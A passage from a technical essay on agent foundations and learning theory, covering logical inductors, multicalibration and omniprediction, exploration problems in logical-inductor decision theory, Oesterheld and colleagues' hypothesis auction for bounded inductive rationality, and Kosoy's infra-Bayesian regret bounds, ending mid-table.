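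Logical inductors are also calibrated, under certain conditions. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the average price matches the share of true claims in the long run if that share converges. If it doesn't, they prove only that the two come arbitrarily close infinitely often. For example, suppose the claims come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and one unpredictable digit decides all the claims in a block. The right price for each claim is 50 cents, but the share of true claims may never settle, as with the coin whose runs doubled in length. The match is also guaranteed on any selection of claims spaced out enough for a polynomial-time program to find out how one claim turned out before the market has to price the next.

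The same reasoning applies to statements that aren't mathematical. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the statements could be about the bits of a webcam image. If every even-numbered bit were 1, a trader could buy "the next even-numbered bit is 1" whenever its price fell below 99 cents, and the prices would have to come to reflect this pattern however complicated the odd-numbered bits were.

### Kosoy's criticisms

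*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* makes three objections to logical induction beyond Kosoy's two discussed earlier (that it is about beliefs and not reward, and that it gives no useful rates). First, a logical inductor learns from a fixed sequence of theorems. Kosoy expects this to be astronomically inefficient, because an agent should choose which programs to run based on what it needs to know. Second, the theory doesn't address how to keep the forecaster's own computation feasible. Third, a logical inductor doesn't use what it has learned to improve how it learns.

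Garrabrant and colleagues already conceded much of this in 2016. They say that their algorithm isn't meant for practical use, that it uses its resources inefficiently and that there is no obvious way to focus it on a particular question. They compare it with Solomonoff induction, which nobody can run but shares its basic idea with many practical methods for combining the advice of experts. They add that a designer could admit only faster traders, such as those that run in linear time, to get a forecaster that needs less computation but learns fewer patterns.

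The lack of rates is harder to fix. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. Such a program could be used to decide whether any given statement is provable, which no program can do in general. One would search for a proof while watching for the price to fall outside some margin after the day calculated for that margin. One of these must happen, because the price of an unprovable statement converges to less than $1. This rules out rates for all theorems at once, but not for a smaller set of tests on data that arrive promptly.

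### Multicalibration

Machine learning researchers have developed a version of this approach with explicit rates. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018 to make risk scores accurate for many overlapping groups of people. Suppose a score gives 1,000 patients a 30% risk and 300 of them fall ill. The score is calibrated on these patients as a whole, but perhaps 20% of the younger half fell ill and 40% of the older half.

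A predictor is multicalibrated for a class C of groups if, for every group in C and every value v,

| (share of the group's members with prediction v who fall ill) − v | ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance, and the definition ignores combinations of group and value that are too rare to matter. The groups play the part of checking rules. The class C might contain every group that a small decision tree can pick out, and the groups can overlap in any way. In this basic version the patients are independent draws from one fixed population, but the relation between their features and their health can be as complicated as it likes.

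The learning method starts by predicting 50% for everyone. It then repeatedly looks for a group and a predicted value that violate the condition, and shifts those predictions to match the observed share. If the people affected make up a fraction g of the population and their predictions shift by more than α, the mean squared error falls by more than g·α². The error starts at 0.25 and can't go below zero, so with g = 0.05 and α = 0.1, the method stops after at most 500 corrections.

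The resulting predictor is only moderately more complex than the tests, since it consists of at most 500 corrections that each check membership in one group. The amount of data grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from a thousand groups to a million only about doubles that part of the data requirement. Finding a violated group can take much more computation. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that it is essentially as hard as weak agnostic learning of C, which only requires finding a hypothesis slightly better than chance when a good one exists. This is infeasible for many rich classes in the worst case.

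### Outcome indistinguishability

Cynthia Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2021) restated the goal in the language of cryptography. Nature produces a person x and a real outcome y. The predictor can produce an artificial outcome y′ for the same person by tossing a coin with its predicted probability. A predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests if every test A in the class satisfies

| Pr[A accepts (x, y)] − Pr[A accepts (x, y′)] | ≤ ε

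Such tests cannot distinguish the predictor's model of the world from the real world. Dwork and colleagues define four levels by what a test is given besides the person and the outcome. At the first level it is given nothing more, and the requirement only concerns average errors within groups. At the second it is also given the prediction for that person, which makes the requirement essentially equivalent to multicalibration. The third level adds access to predictions for other people, and the fourth adds access to the predictor's code. Dwork and colleagues construct predictors for all four levels, but give evidence that the last two require more complex predictors.

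In 2024 Dwork, Chris Hays and colleagues pointed out that a slight modification of Vovk's method gives simple algorithms for outcome indistinguishability when people arrive one at a time, with no assumption about how they are chosen. Researchers in the two areas had found much the same solution.

### From forecasts to decisions

Omniprediction, which Parikshit Gopalan, Adam Kalai and colleagues defined in 2022, connects these tests to reward. An omnipredictor is a single predictor that many decision makers can use, even if they have different loss functions. Each decision maker applies a simple rule to the prediction and does almost as well as the best hypothesis in a class C for their loss function.

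Suppose two farmers would each lose 10 if rain fell on an uncovered crop. Covering the crop costs one farmer 2 and the other 4. When the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain, the expected loss from leaving a crop uncovered is 3, so the first farmer should cover the crop and the second shouldn't. The forecaster doesn't need to know either farmer's costs.

Gopalan and colleagues proved that a multicalibrated predictor is an omnipredictor for a large family of losses, roughly the convex ones. To see why, suppose a hypothesis outputs "cover the crop" on some of the days with a forecast of 30%. If the forecasts are multicalibrated for the groups that this hypothesis defines, it rains on about 30% of those days and about 30% of the other days with the same forecast, so the hypothesis adds nothing useful to the forecast.

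This agnostic guarantee partly answers the complaint that such results are only about belief, because it limits the loss from acting on the forecasts.

Recent results show that good decisions can require less data than good calibration. When data arrive one at a time, the best known methods had a total calibration error on the order of T^(2/3) after T forecasts. This rate, from Foster and Vohra's work, stood until 2025, when Yuval Dagan, Constantinos Daskalakis and colleagues reduced the exponent very slightly. They also proved that no method can bring the exponent below about 0.54. In January 2026 Natalie Collina, Jiuyao Lu and colleagues proved that multicalibration error must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, even with only three groups, if group membership can depend on the forecast.

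Omniprediction is faster than multicalibration. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025) gave an algorithm whose regret grows roughly as √(T·log|C|) for every loss in a broad family at once, which is nearly the best possible rate for a single loss. If we ignore constants and logarithms of T, an average error of 0.01 takes about a million steps at the multicalibration rate, but about 140,000 at the omniprediction rate when C contains a million hypotheses. An agent that only needs good decisions therefore shouldn't require full multicalibration.

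### When the forecast changes the outcome

These guarantees compare decisions on the same recorded outcomes, which makes sense for the farmers because covering a crop doesn't change the weather. It makes less sense for a hospital that treats patients with high risk scores, because the recorded outcomes depend on which patients it treated. A different rule would have led to different treatments and outcomes.

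Passing every test may not be desirable when forecasts influence events. Suppose a bank fails whenever the public forecast of its failure is above 50%, because depositors then withdraw their money, and survives otherwise. A forecaster that always says 100% is right every time, and so is one that always says 0%. Both pass every test that compares forecasts with outcomes, although the depositors would much prefer the one that says 0%.

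## How can an agent turn cheap hypotheses into good actions?

An agent can use a good forecaster to predict the result of each action, then take the action with the best forecast. But the agent, like AIXI, only sees the result of the action it takes. A false forecast about another action can therefore go uncorrected, and may be the reason the agent never takes that action.

### A false belief that costs nothing

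*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows how this can happen even with a logical inductor, a forecaster whose market prices no polynomial-time trader can exploit. Each day an agent takes either $5 or $10, and its reward is a tenth of the amount, so 0.5 or 1. It picks the choice with the higher expected reward according to the market. These expectations come from conditional bets. For example, if the agent takes the $5, the market cancels any bet on the reward for taking the $10 and returns the stakes.

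Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It bets that the reward will be 0.5 if the agent takes the 5 and 0 if the agent takes the 10, so the agent takes the 5 and gets 0.5. The trader's first bet was accurate and the market cancels the second, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day, and the agent keeps taking the 5 forever. Leike's dogmatic prior produces a similar error, in which the agent avoids an action because it expects a punishment, and so never finds out that there is none.

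This is a worst case, and it is hard to say how often a logical inductor would contain such a trader. A reply to Garrabrant's essay points out that in this game, a slightly modified inductor could rely on what it has already proved about the rewards. But the game represents problems where the agent can't prove what the results of its actions would be and has to learn from experience.

### Exploration and its price

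The standard remedy is to explore by occasionally taking every action, whatever the forecasts. In a 2020 talk, *What Would I Do*, Garrabrant describes an agent that generates the randomness for this itself. In the dollar game, the agent looks up the market's probability that it will take the 10, and takes the 10 if that probability is below a small number ε, such as 0.01. If the probability stayed below 0.01, the agent would take the 10 every day, and a trader could get rich by betting that it would. If the probability stayed well above 0.01 and the agent never took the 10, a trader could get rich by betting against it. So the probability settles near 0.01, and the agent takes the 10 on rare days that no trader can predict. On those days the rich trader's false bet counts, and that trader eventually runs out of money. The agent then takes the 10 almost always, and explores the 5 about 1%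 of the time.

An agent that explores at a fixed rate keeps losing reward. *Density Zero Exploration*, which writes up another of Garrabrant's ideas, lets the rate fall to zero, but it can't fall too quickly. If the agent explores with probability 2^−n on day n, the probabilities add up to only 1, and a rich trader can survive the few explorations. With probability 1/n, the total grows without limit, though it reaches only about 14 in the first million days. But a trader could choose to interfere only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, where the probabilities add up to 2.

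The solution is to list every set of days that an efficient program can pick out and give each set X a positive weight p(X), with the weights adding up to 1. On the k-th day in X, the agent explores with probability at least p(X)/k. The expected number of explorations in each set then grows without limit, yet the probability of exploring on day n still goes to zero. This can be very slow. If the powers of 2 have a weight of 0.1, that weight guarantees one expected exploration only by the 12,367th power of 2. *A Difficulty With Density Zero Exploration* points out that traders must also learn reasonably soon, on at least some of the days, whether the agent explored.

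Exploring less often over time doesn't remove the more serious dangers. An agent that explores forever still tries every option infinitely often, including ones it may not survive. *Musings on Exploration* gives the examples of launching a nuclear arsenal and flying downwards when close to the ground. *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* argues that in any environment that is even slightly difficult and dangerous, exploring enough to guarantee strong performance in the limit is enough to destroy the agent.

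Forecasts about rare actions are also less accurate, because to forecast the reward from an action, the forecaster in effect divides by the probability of taking it. If the agent takes the action on 1% of days, an error of 0.001 before the division becomes an error of 0.1.

Exploration can also mislead the agent. Suppose someone pays the agent a large bonus on days when the market predicts it will take the 5. Exploration is unpredictable, so it doesn't change the bonus, and the 10 always looks better in the agent's data. Garrabrant shows that the agent settles on the 10 and loses the bonus. *Predictable Exploration* attributes this to the agent learning only what happens when it takes an action unpredictably. Exploring on a predictable schedule doesn't easily fix the problem, because the forecaster could then predict which action was coming and would again have little basis for judging the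 others.

*Musings on Exploration* argues that an agent should try an action only if it expects the value of the information to outweigh the downsides, as a Bayes-optimal agent does. But according to a reply to the essay, finding the Bayes-optimal policy generally takes far more computation than following a simple rule for exploring.

### Hypotheses that promise a reward

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, don't use forecasts for untaken actions or refer to the rewards those actions would have brought. Their agent faces a sequence of decision problems. In round t it sees a finite list of options, chooses one, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Later problems may depend on earlier choices, but the agent aims only for the current round's reward.

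Oesterheld and colleagues leave those rewards undefined because of cases like their Simplified Adversarial Offer. One option gives a reward of 1/2 for certain. The other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option on this problem, and 0 otherwise. If a deterministic agent takes the sure 1/2, the other option is worth 1, and if it takes the other option, that option is worth 0. It takes the worse option either way, so no deterministic agent can know what both options are worth and take the better one.

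A hypothesis in this theory consists of a recommended option and a promised reward for each round, such as "take the 10 and get 1", rather than a description of the environment. The agent also estimates its reward when it chooses. The hypothesis class can be any list of programs, such as all those whose running time in round t is at most proportional to some function g(t). Oesterheld and colleagues call these efficiently computable.

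They call an agent a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions. The first is that it must not overestimate on average. For every ε > 0, there must be a time after which

(1/T) · Σ (estimate − reward) ≤ ε

where the sum runs over the first T rounds. The second condition concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent's own estimate. The agent rejects a hypothesis in each round where this happens. If it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, it must also have tested it, by taking the recommended option in some set of rounds, and the hypothesis must have fallen short. More exactly, its record

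Σ over the tests so far of (reward − promise)

must go to minus infinity along the rounds in which the agent rejects it. The agent needn't test a hypothesis that outpromises it only finitely often.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. For example, an agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, however badly it chooses. But almost any hypothesis then promises more than the agent estimates. If one of these hypotheses delivers the rewards it promises, that hypothesis's record can't fall, and the agent violates the second condition. To meet both conditions, the agent has to raise its estimates to the level that reliable hypotheses promise, and then earn enough reward that it isn't overestimating.

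An agent that follows whichever policy has earned the most when tried can end up with a worse one, because it may have tested the policies in different kinds of rounds. Suppose rounds offering a choice of 0.2 or 0.4 alternate with rounds offering 0.6 or 0.9. One policy always takes the larger number. The other takes the smallest number above 1/2, or the larger number if neither is above 1/2. If the agent happens to test the first policy only in the poor rounds and the second only in the rich ones, the first earns 0.4 per round and the second 0.6, so the worse policy looks better. Judging hypotheses by whether they earn what they promise removes this bias, because a hypothesis that promises the larger number earns exactly that in whichever rounds the agent tests it. Choosing the tests at random would also work, but only if the environment can't predict the agent's random choices.

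### An auction between hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by giving each hypothesis a stock of imaginary money, its wealth, and holding an auction in every round:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its whole wealth if that is less.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and uses the winning bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
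4. Every hypothesis on the list so far receives a small allowance. One suitable amount for hypothesis number i in round t is 1/(t·i²).

In a short example run that ignores the allowance, two hypotheses each start with a wealth of 2. "Safe" promises a reward of 0.6 and recommends an option that always yields 0.6. "Risky" promises 0.9 but recommends an option that always yields 0.1.

| Round | Bid of Safe | Bid of Risky | Reward | Wealth of Safe afterwards | Wealth of Risky afterwards |
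|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.4 |

Risky wins twice and loses 0.8 each time. From round 3 it can't afford to outbid Safe, and the agent earns 0.6.

With the allowance, Risky's wealth eventually passes 0.6 again, and it wins another round, which tests it again. It loses about 0.5 in that round, and its wealth has to build up again before the next test. If Risky is second on the list, its allowance in round t is 1/(4t), and the round number of each test is about seven times that of the one before. The tests never stop, but their share of all rounds goes to zero. If the risky option has improved and now gives a reward of 0.95, a single test is enough for the agent to switch to it, because Risky pays about 0.6, receives 0.95, and has enough wealth for its full bid of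 0.9 from then on.

No hypothesis in this auction can bet against an option, so none can play the role of Garrabrant's rich trader. A rich hypothesis that recommends the 5 can keep "take the 10 and get 1" from winning only by bidding 1 itself. It then wins, the agent takes the 5, and the hypothesis loses 0.5 each time until its money runs out.

The allowance also explains why the construction meets both conditions. If the agent keeps rejecting a hypothesis, that hypothesis must have too little money to bid the full amount it promises. Its total allowance grows without limit, so it must have lost an unlimited amount in its tests. The total by which the agent overestimates can't exceed the total allowance handed out, and that total becomes negligible when averaged over all rounds.

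In each round the algorithm needs to run only the finitely many hypotheses that have started to receive an allowance, and the designer can add new ones as slowly as they like. The agent is therefore only slightly slower than its hypotheses, with a running time proportional to g(t)·q(t), where q can be almost any function that goes to infinity, however slowly.

The agent can't be as fast as its hypotheses, except in trivial cases. If it were, some hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test that hypothesis, even though it would outpromise the agent whenever the agent's estimate was below 1. The agent therefore still has to be more powerful than anything in its hypothesis class, as a Bayesian agent usually does, but the gap can be very small.

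### What the agent learns to earn

The first guarantee applies when efficient programs can, in each round, compute a number L(t) and identify an option that pays at least L(t) whenever the agent takes it. In the limit, the average reward of a BRIA is then at least the average of L(t). The proof uses the hypothesis that recommends this option and promises L(t). Because the option always pays at least that much, the hypothesis's record can never go to minus infinity, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimates are therefore at least L(t). Since the agent doesn't overestimate on average, its average reward must also be at least the average of L(t) in the limit.

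This is a property guarantee for action, where the property is that a certain option gives a reward of at least L(t). The promises also cover some combinations of properties. In the earlier example, option A gives at least 0.6 on even rounds and option B gives at least 0.6 on odd rounds. One hypothesis can recommend A, promising 0.6 on even rounds and 0 on odd ones, while another recommends B and promises 0.6 on odd rounds and 0 on even ones. A promise of 0 works like abstaining, as a sleeping specialist does. Because the agent has to match both hypotheses, it learns to get 0.6 overall, even if no single hypothesis in its class covers both kinds of round.

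In the adversarial offer, the guarantee means the agent learns to earn 1/2. The other option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the share of rounds in which the agent takes the sure payment goes to 1.

The agent would have high regret here, because each time it takes the sure 1/2, the other option would have paid 1. If the agent can randomise independently of the environment, known algorithms bring its average regret to zero. But Oesterheld and colleagues argue that low regret is sometimes the wrong aim. In their example, the agent chooses option A with probability p. Option A pays 1/4 + p/2, and option B always pays p/4 more than A. An agent that always takes A earns 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, since B would have paid 1, while an agent that always takes B earns 0.25 with no regret.

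The second guarantee covers lotteries. If an efficiently identifiable option gives independent random rewards with efficiently computable means, then with probability 1 the agent's average reward is, in the limit, at least the average of those means. The proof uses hypotheses that recommend the lottery and promise slightly less than its mean. By the law of large numbers, their records become positive over many tests, so the agent can't keep rejecting them.

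The same holds for rewards that only look random. Suppose that in round t the agent can take either a known reward x(t) or a reward equal to the 2^t-th binary digit of π. The digit soon becomes infeasible to calculate, but a BRIA learns to take the digit when x(t) is below 1/2 and the known reward when x(t) is above 1/2. If the known rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this earns 0.625 on average, while always taking the same option earns 0.5.

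This works only if no program with the agent's own resources can select in advance infinitely many rounds on which the average digit differs from 1/2 in the limit. Otherwise the agent might inadvertently test the lottery mostly on bad rounds and wrongly reject it. The digits of π appear to be unpredictable in this way, but nobody has proved it.

### Two such agents in a game

When two BRIAs play the same game in every round, each learns to earn at least its maximin payoff, which is the most it can guarantee with a fixed action whatever the other player does. This follows from the first guarantee. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a kind of converse, which they call a folk theorem. If a correlated strategy profile (a probability distribution over pairs of actions) gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, then for any hypothesis classes there are two BRIAs whose long-run frequencies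 of play come arbitrarily close to it.

Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6 and mutual defection 0.2, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator 0. Defecting guarantees at least 0.2, the maximin payoff. Two BRIAs can still cooperate nearly always. They share a random signal and cooperate in, say, 96% of rounds, always estimating a reward of 0.5. The other 4% are test rounds, in which one player tries an action and the other makes the reply that hurts it most, in this case defecting. The hypothesis "defect and get 1" predicts more than either agent's estimate in every round. But each agent tests it only when the other player defects too, so defecting yields 0.2 and the hypothesis's record falls by 0.8 each time.

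These agents care only about the present round, and they cooperate because they have learned from their tests that defecting leads to low rewards. Folk theorems for repeated games usually rely instead on players' fear of punishment in later rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues contrast these agents with standard methods such as regret minimisation, which necessarily end in mutual defection.

But the tests in this construction aren't representative, and the two conditions don't require them to be. The hypothesis "cooperate and get 0.6" also outpromises the agents, but they test it only when the other player defects, even though its promise would hold in 96% of rounds. Promises protect against a biased choice of rounds, but not against an opponent who behaves differently during tests.

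The theorem also allows much worse outcomes. Two BRIAs could settle close to a pattern of 90% mutual defection and 10% mutual cooperation, which gives each of them a payoff of 0.24. In matching pennies, where the winner gets 1 and the loser 0, the maximin payoff from a fixed action is 0, so the theorem guarantees nothing above the lowest possible payoff. A player who can randomise independently of the opponent can secure 1/2, but the criterion does not require an agent to randomise well.

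### Slow learning and costly tests

All these theorems concern the limit, so an agent can behave in any way for the first billion rounds without violating either condition. The auction illustrates how long the delays can be. To outbid a rival that reliably earns 0.6, a hypothesis needs more than 0.6 in wealth. With an allowance of 1/(t·i²), the tenth hypothesis on the list takes about 10^27 rounds to save that much.

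A larger allowance of 1/(√t·i²), which also satisfies the conditions of the proof, reduces the number of rounds the tenth hypothesis needs to about 1,100. This loosens the bound on average overestimation, which after a million rounds is about 0.003 instead of 0.00002. But a program 20 bits long might be in about millionth place on the list, and would still need about 10^23 rounds.

Long-run averages can also hide mistakes in rare but important decisions. If the important decisions come in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, an agent can get every one of them wrong without changing its long-run average, and the theorems still hold.

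The agent must also be able to recover from its tests. A hypothesis that recommends a terrible option and promises a reward of 1 will keep winning auctions, at longer and longer intervals, so a BRIA faces the main danger of exploration, which is that a test can do lasting harm. If one test left it with only worthless options, it would still satisfy every theorem, because the theorems compare its rewards only with what its later options offer.

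The auction also credits each reward to the hypothesis that won that round. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0.4 and raises the reward in each of the next ten rounds by 0.3. Any later gains would be credited to the winners of the later rounds, so a hypothesis that recommends the second option can't promise more than 0.4 without falling short, and it loses the auction. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest in a footnote that combinatorial auctions, which let bidders bid on several items together, could let the agent optimise across decisions, but they don't develop the idea.

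## What is gained by planning for the worst in everything the agent cannot model?

An agent can use infra-Bayesianism to plan over many steps, which it cannot do with the auction between hypotheses. Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced this theory of learning with incomplete hypotheses in 2020. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents it as a solution to the grain-of-truth problem in Bayesian learning. The agent plans as if everything its hypothesis leaves open will turn out as badly as possible.

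### Laws, and an adversary called Murphy

An ordinary hypothesis gives a single probability distribution for the next observation, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a closed convex set of distributions, called a credal set, and leaves open which one applies.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) motivates credal sets with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a $100 bet on either color less if the ball comes from the second urn. No single probability of red explains this, because if the bet on red is worth less than $50, the bet on black must be worth more. But if someone thinks the probability of red in the second urn could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and values each bet by its worst case, then both bets are worth $40.

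A law specifies a credal set for each history and action. An environment obeys the law if it always draws the next observation from a distribution in the permitted set. It may choose a different distribution each time, and its choice may depend on anything that has happened so far. The agent imagines that an adversary called Murphy makes these choices, knows the agent's policy, and wants the agent to earn as little as possible. The value of a policy π under a law L is therefore

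V_L(π) = min over environments μ that obey L of the value of π in μ

and its regret relative to L is

(max over policies π′ of V_L(π′)) − V_L(π)

The maximum in the formula is V(P) in the property guarantee, where P is the set of environments that obey L. So a policy with low regret for every law in a class satisfies the property guarantee for that class.

The table shows how knowing one regularity can raise the guaranteed value. The agent has two actions, A and B, with rewards between 0 and 1, and the entries are worst-case averages.

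| What the agent knows | Always A | Always B | Toss a fair coin | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A averages between 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Also, B averages between 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| Only that one action pays 1 and the other 0, and Murphy fixes which before the agent chooses | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row shows why an infra-Bayesian agent may need to randomise. If it always chose A, Murphy would always put the reward on B. If it chooses by coin toss, it earns 0.5 on average wherever Murphy puts the reward.

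### Updating without abandoning a plan

Credal sets are older than infra-Bayesianism. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy says she and Appel contributed to the rule for updating credal sets and combined these sets with ideas from reinforcement learning, such as regret bounds.

Updating a credal set in the obvious way, by conditioning each of its distributions on the observation, can make an agent abandon a good plan. Suppose an urn holds 10 red balls and 20 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. If it is yellow, the agent wins 1. If not, the agent bets on red or black, and wins 1 if the bet is right.

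Before the draw, a plan to bet on black guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning, because 20 of the 30 balls would win. A plan to bet on red guarantees only 1/3, because there may be no yellow balls. Now the agent hears that the ball isn't yellow. If it conditions each distribution on this, the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3 and the probability of red from 1/3 to 1. Red now has the better worst case, so the agent switches to red, even though its plan already allowed for this news.

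The infra-Bayesian rule avoids this by recording the reward expected under each distribution if the observation had been different. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) represents each possibility by a distribution μ with a scale λ and an offset b, which together value a reward function g at λ·E_μ[g] + b. After an observation, the agent keeps only the part of μ that fits it and adds the expected reward from the rest of μ to b.

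If there are y yellow balls, a bet on red is now worth 10/30 + y/30, and a bet on black is worth (20 − y)/30 + y/30. The worst cases are again 1/3 and 2/3, so the agent sticks to its plan. A final rescaling doesn't change the order of the bets. If the agent starts with a single distribution, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

### Why infra-bandits are learnable

An infra-bandit is a law in which the credal set depends only on the current action. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* proves that an agent with finitely many actions can learn any class of infra-bandits, with regret now measured relative to each law. In outline, the proof goes as follows:

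1. If the agent knew the law, it could always take the action with the highest worst-case expected reward. Call this action a and its worst-case reward v.
2. Since it doesn't know the law, it uses the ordinary bandit policy of mostly taking the action with the best average so far, and never quite stops trying the others.
3. Whatever Murphy does, the expected reward of a is at least v each time the agent takes it. By the law of large numbers, its average eventually stays above v or very close to it.
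4. The agent then prefers another action only while that action has an even higher average. So the agent's overall average also ends up at v or above, apart from the shrinking cost of exploration.

Murphy can try to mislead the agent, but must first give it high rewards. Suppose A guarantees an average reward of 0.6 per turn, and Murphy makes B give a reward of 1 for 100 turns and nothing after that. After 67 turns without a reward, B's average falls below 0.6 and the agent goes back to A. Over those 167 turns, the agent has still earned about 0.6 per turn from B, which is about what A guarantees.

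The policy in this proof follows the averages, as an ordinary bandit algorithm does, and never calculates a worst case. The standard of comparison is pessimistic, but an agent can meet it without behaving pessimistically.

Kosoy has proved a similar result for finite communicating laws, the counterpart of finite communicating decision processes. In a communicating law, the agent must be able to get from any state to any other whatever Murphy does within the law. This condition is stronger than the classical one because Murphy may act to keep the agent from reaching its target state.

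### How fast an agent can learn

Kosoy studies how quickly an agent learns in infra-bandits that may have infinitely many actions. In one of her examples, an agent sets the traffic lights at two junctions every day. One road leads to the beach, another to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The expected total number of trips to the beach and cinema is fixed but unknown, and so is the expected traffic on the third road. But the split between beach and cinema can vary in any way with the weather, the films or the lights themselves.

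A hypothesis here consists of just two numbers. Standard methods don't apply, because a given setting of the lights has no fixed average result, and because drivers may change their habits abruptly when a red light passes a certain length. Kosoy's theorem still applies. It bounds the regret after N turns by roughly

G · D² · W^(5/6) · √N

where D is the dimension of the space that contains the hypotheses, W is the number of independent equations in each hypothesis, and G depends on the geometry of the problem. (The formula leaves out logarithms and a term that does not grow with N.) The average regret per turn falls as 1/√N, as it does for ordinary bandits, so coming ten times closer to the guaranteed value takes a hundred times as long.

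As in her slot machine example, the algorithm selects the hypothesis with the highest guaranteed reward among those that still fit the observations. It repeats the best action for that hypothesis until the average outcome rules out a substantial part of the remaining set. The agent thus acts as if the most favorable remaining hypothesis were true, but expects Murphy to choose the worst outcome that hypothesis allows.

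The theorem assumes that each hypothesis restricts only the average outcome, through linear equations. The equations must also vary linearly with the hypothesis's parameters, and the reward must be a convex function of the outcome that doesn't change too steeply. G is large if the equations are badly scaled, or if the averages they allow only just touch the edge of what is possible. Kosoy proves that every bound of this type must depend on both of these geometric factors.

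Learning is much faster when false hypotheses are easy to expose. Suppose that whenever a false hypothesis would lead the agent to a worse action, its predictions for that action differ from the true hypothesis's predictions by at least some fixed amount. The regret then grows only as the logarithm of N.

Replacing the equations with inequalities can make learning very slow. Kosoy describes a problem in which the actions are the points on the surface of a k-dimensional ball and the hypotheses come close to being inequalities. If the hypotheses are chosen suitably for each N, the regret grows at least as fast as N^((k−3)/(k−1)), which is N^0.8 for k = 11 and N^0.98 for k = 101. Roughly, Murphy can respond to each action with an outcome that contradicts only the few hypotheses for which that action is nearly the best, so the agent has to search through the hypotheses almost one by one.

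This is awkward because inequalities such as "A yields at least 0.6" are a natural kind of partial knowledge. They cause trouble when there are too many actions to test and the agent has to use what it learns about one action to judge another. They cause none when there are only a few actions, since the agent can test each action separately, as in the proof for infra-bandits.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) develops a more general theory. It defines the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient of a hypothesis class, which measures how much reward an agent may have to lose while its observations can't yet distinguish the hypotheses. If this coefficient shrinks fast enough as the observations become more informative, and the agent has a good enough forecaster, its regret over T rounds grows more slowly than some power of T with exponent below 1. If the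 coefficient shrinks too slowly, no agent can achieve this.

Their forecaster is a prediction market like the one behind Kosoy's 2017 theorem on incomplete models, with a bettor for each law. They add a pessimistic bettor, who profits if the forecast reward is too high. Suppose a true law guarantees that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, the actual reward is 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecasts never violate the law, so only the pessimistic bettor can correct them.

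For linear problems like those in the 2024 work, Appel and Kosoy improve the dependence on the dimension from D² to D. They also treat tasks with several steps, in which Murphy chooses each next state from a set that the agent has to learn about. With S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, the regret is at most about

H · √(S³ · A · T)

when the guaranteed reward per episode is at most 1. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the average regret under this formula falls below 0.1 after about 40 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is very slow for such a small problem. But the usual standard in adversarial learning, which is the best policy in hindsight, can be far harder to meet. Appel and Kosoy cite a proof that in problems of this kind, the regret against that standard can grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

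Neither work gives a bound on its algorithm's computing time. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a special case of the linear problem, with regret that still grows roughly as √T. "Robust bandits" is a newer name for the 2024 setting. A simpler version of the method keeps an ellipsoid of combinations of actions and average outcomes that are treated as possible, and enlarges the ellipsoid when a new average falls outside it. The agent may never learn the whole law this way, but it doesn't need to know about outcomes that the law permits if Murphy never chooses them.

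### A law that covers most of a pattern

In the earlier square-free example, a policy had low regret in every environment of its class, but took the worse of two actions while the observations had a 1 at every square-free position and a 0 elsewhere. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows that a fairly simple law can rule out this flaw without fully describing the sequence.

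The law sets every position divisible by 4 or 9 to 0 and leaves the others free. A process with 36 states can track which positions are fixed. The law fixes 1/4 + 1/9 − 1/36 = 1/3 of all positions, so 2/3 are free. The share of square-free positions is 6/π², or about 0.608.

Suppose the agent loses 1 point whenever it takes the worse action and 3 points whenever a 1 occurs, and its actions don't affect the observations. The table shows the average loss per turn.

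| Murphy's choice | Share of 1s | Loss from 1s | Loss from the worse action | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1s, if no law forbids it | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
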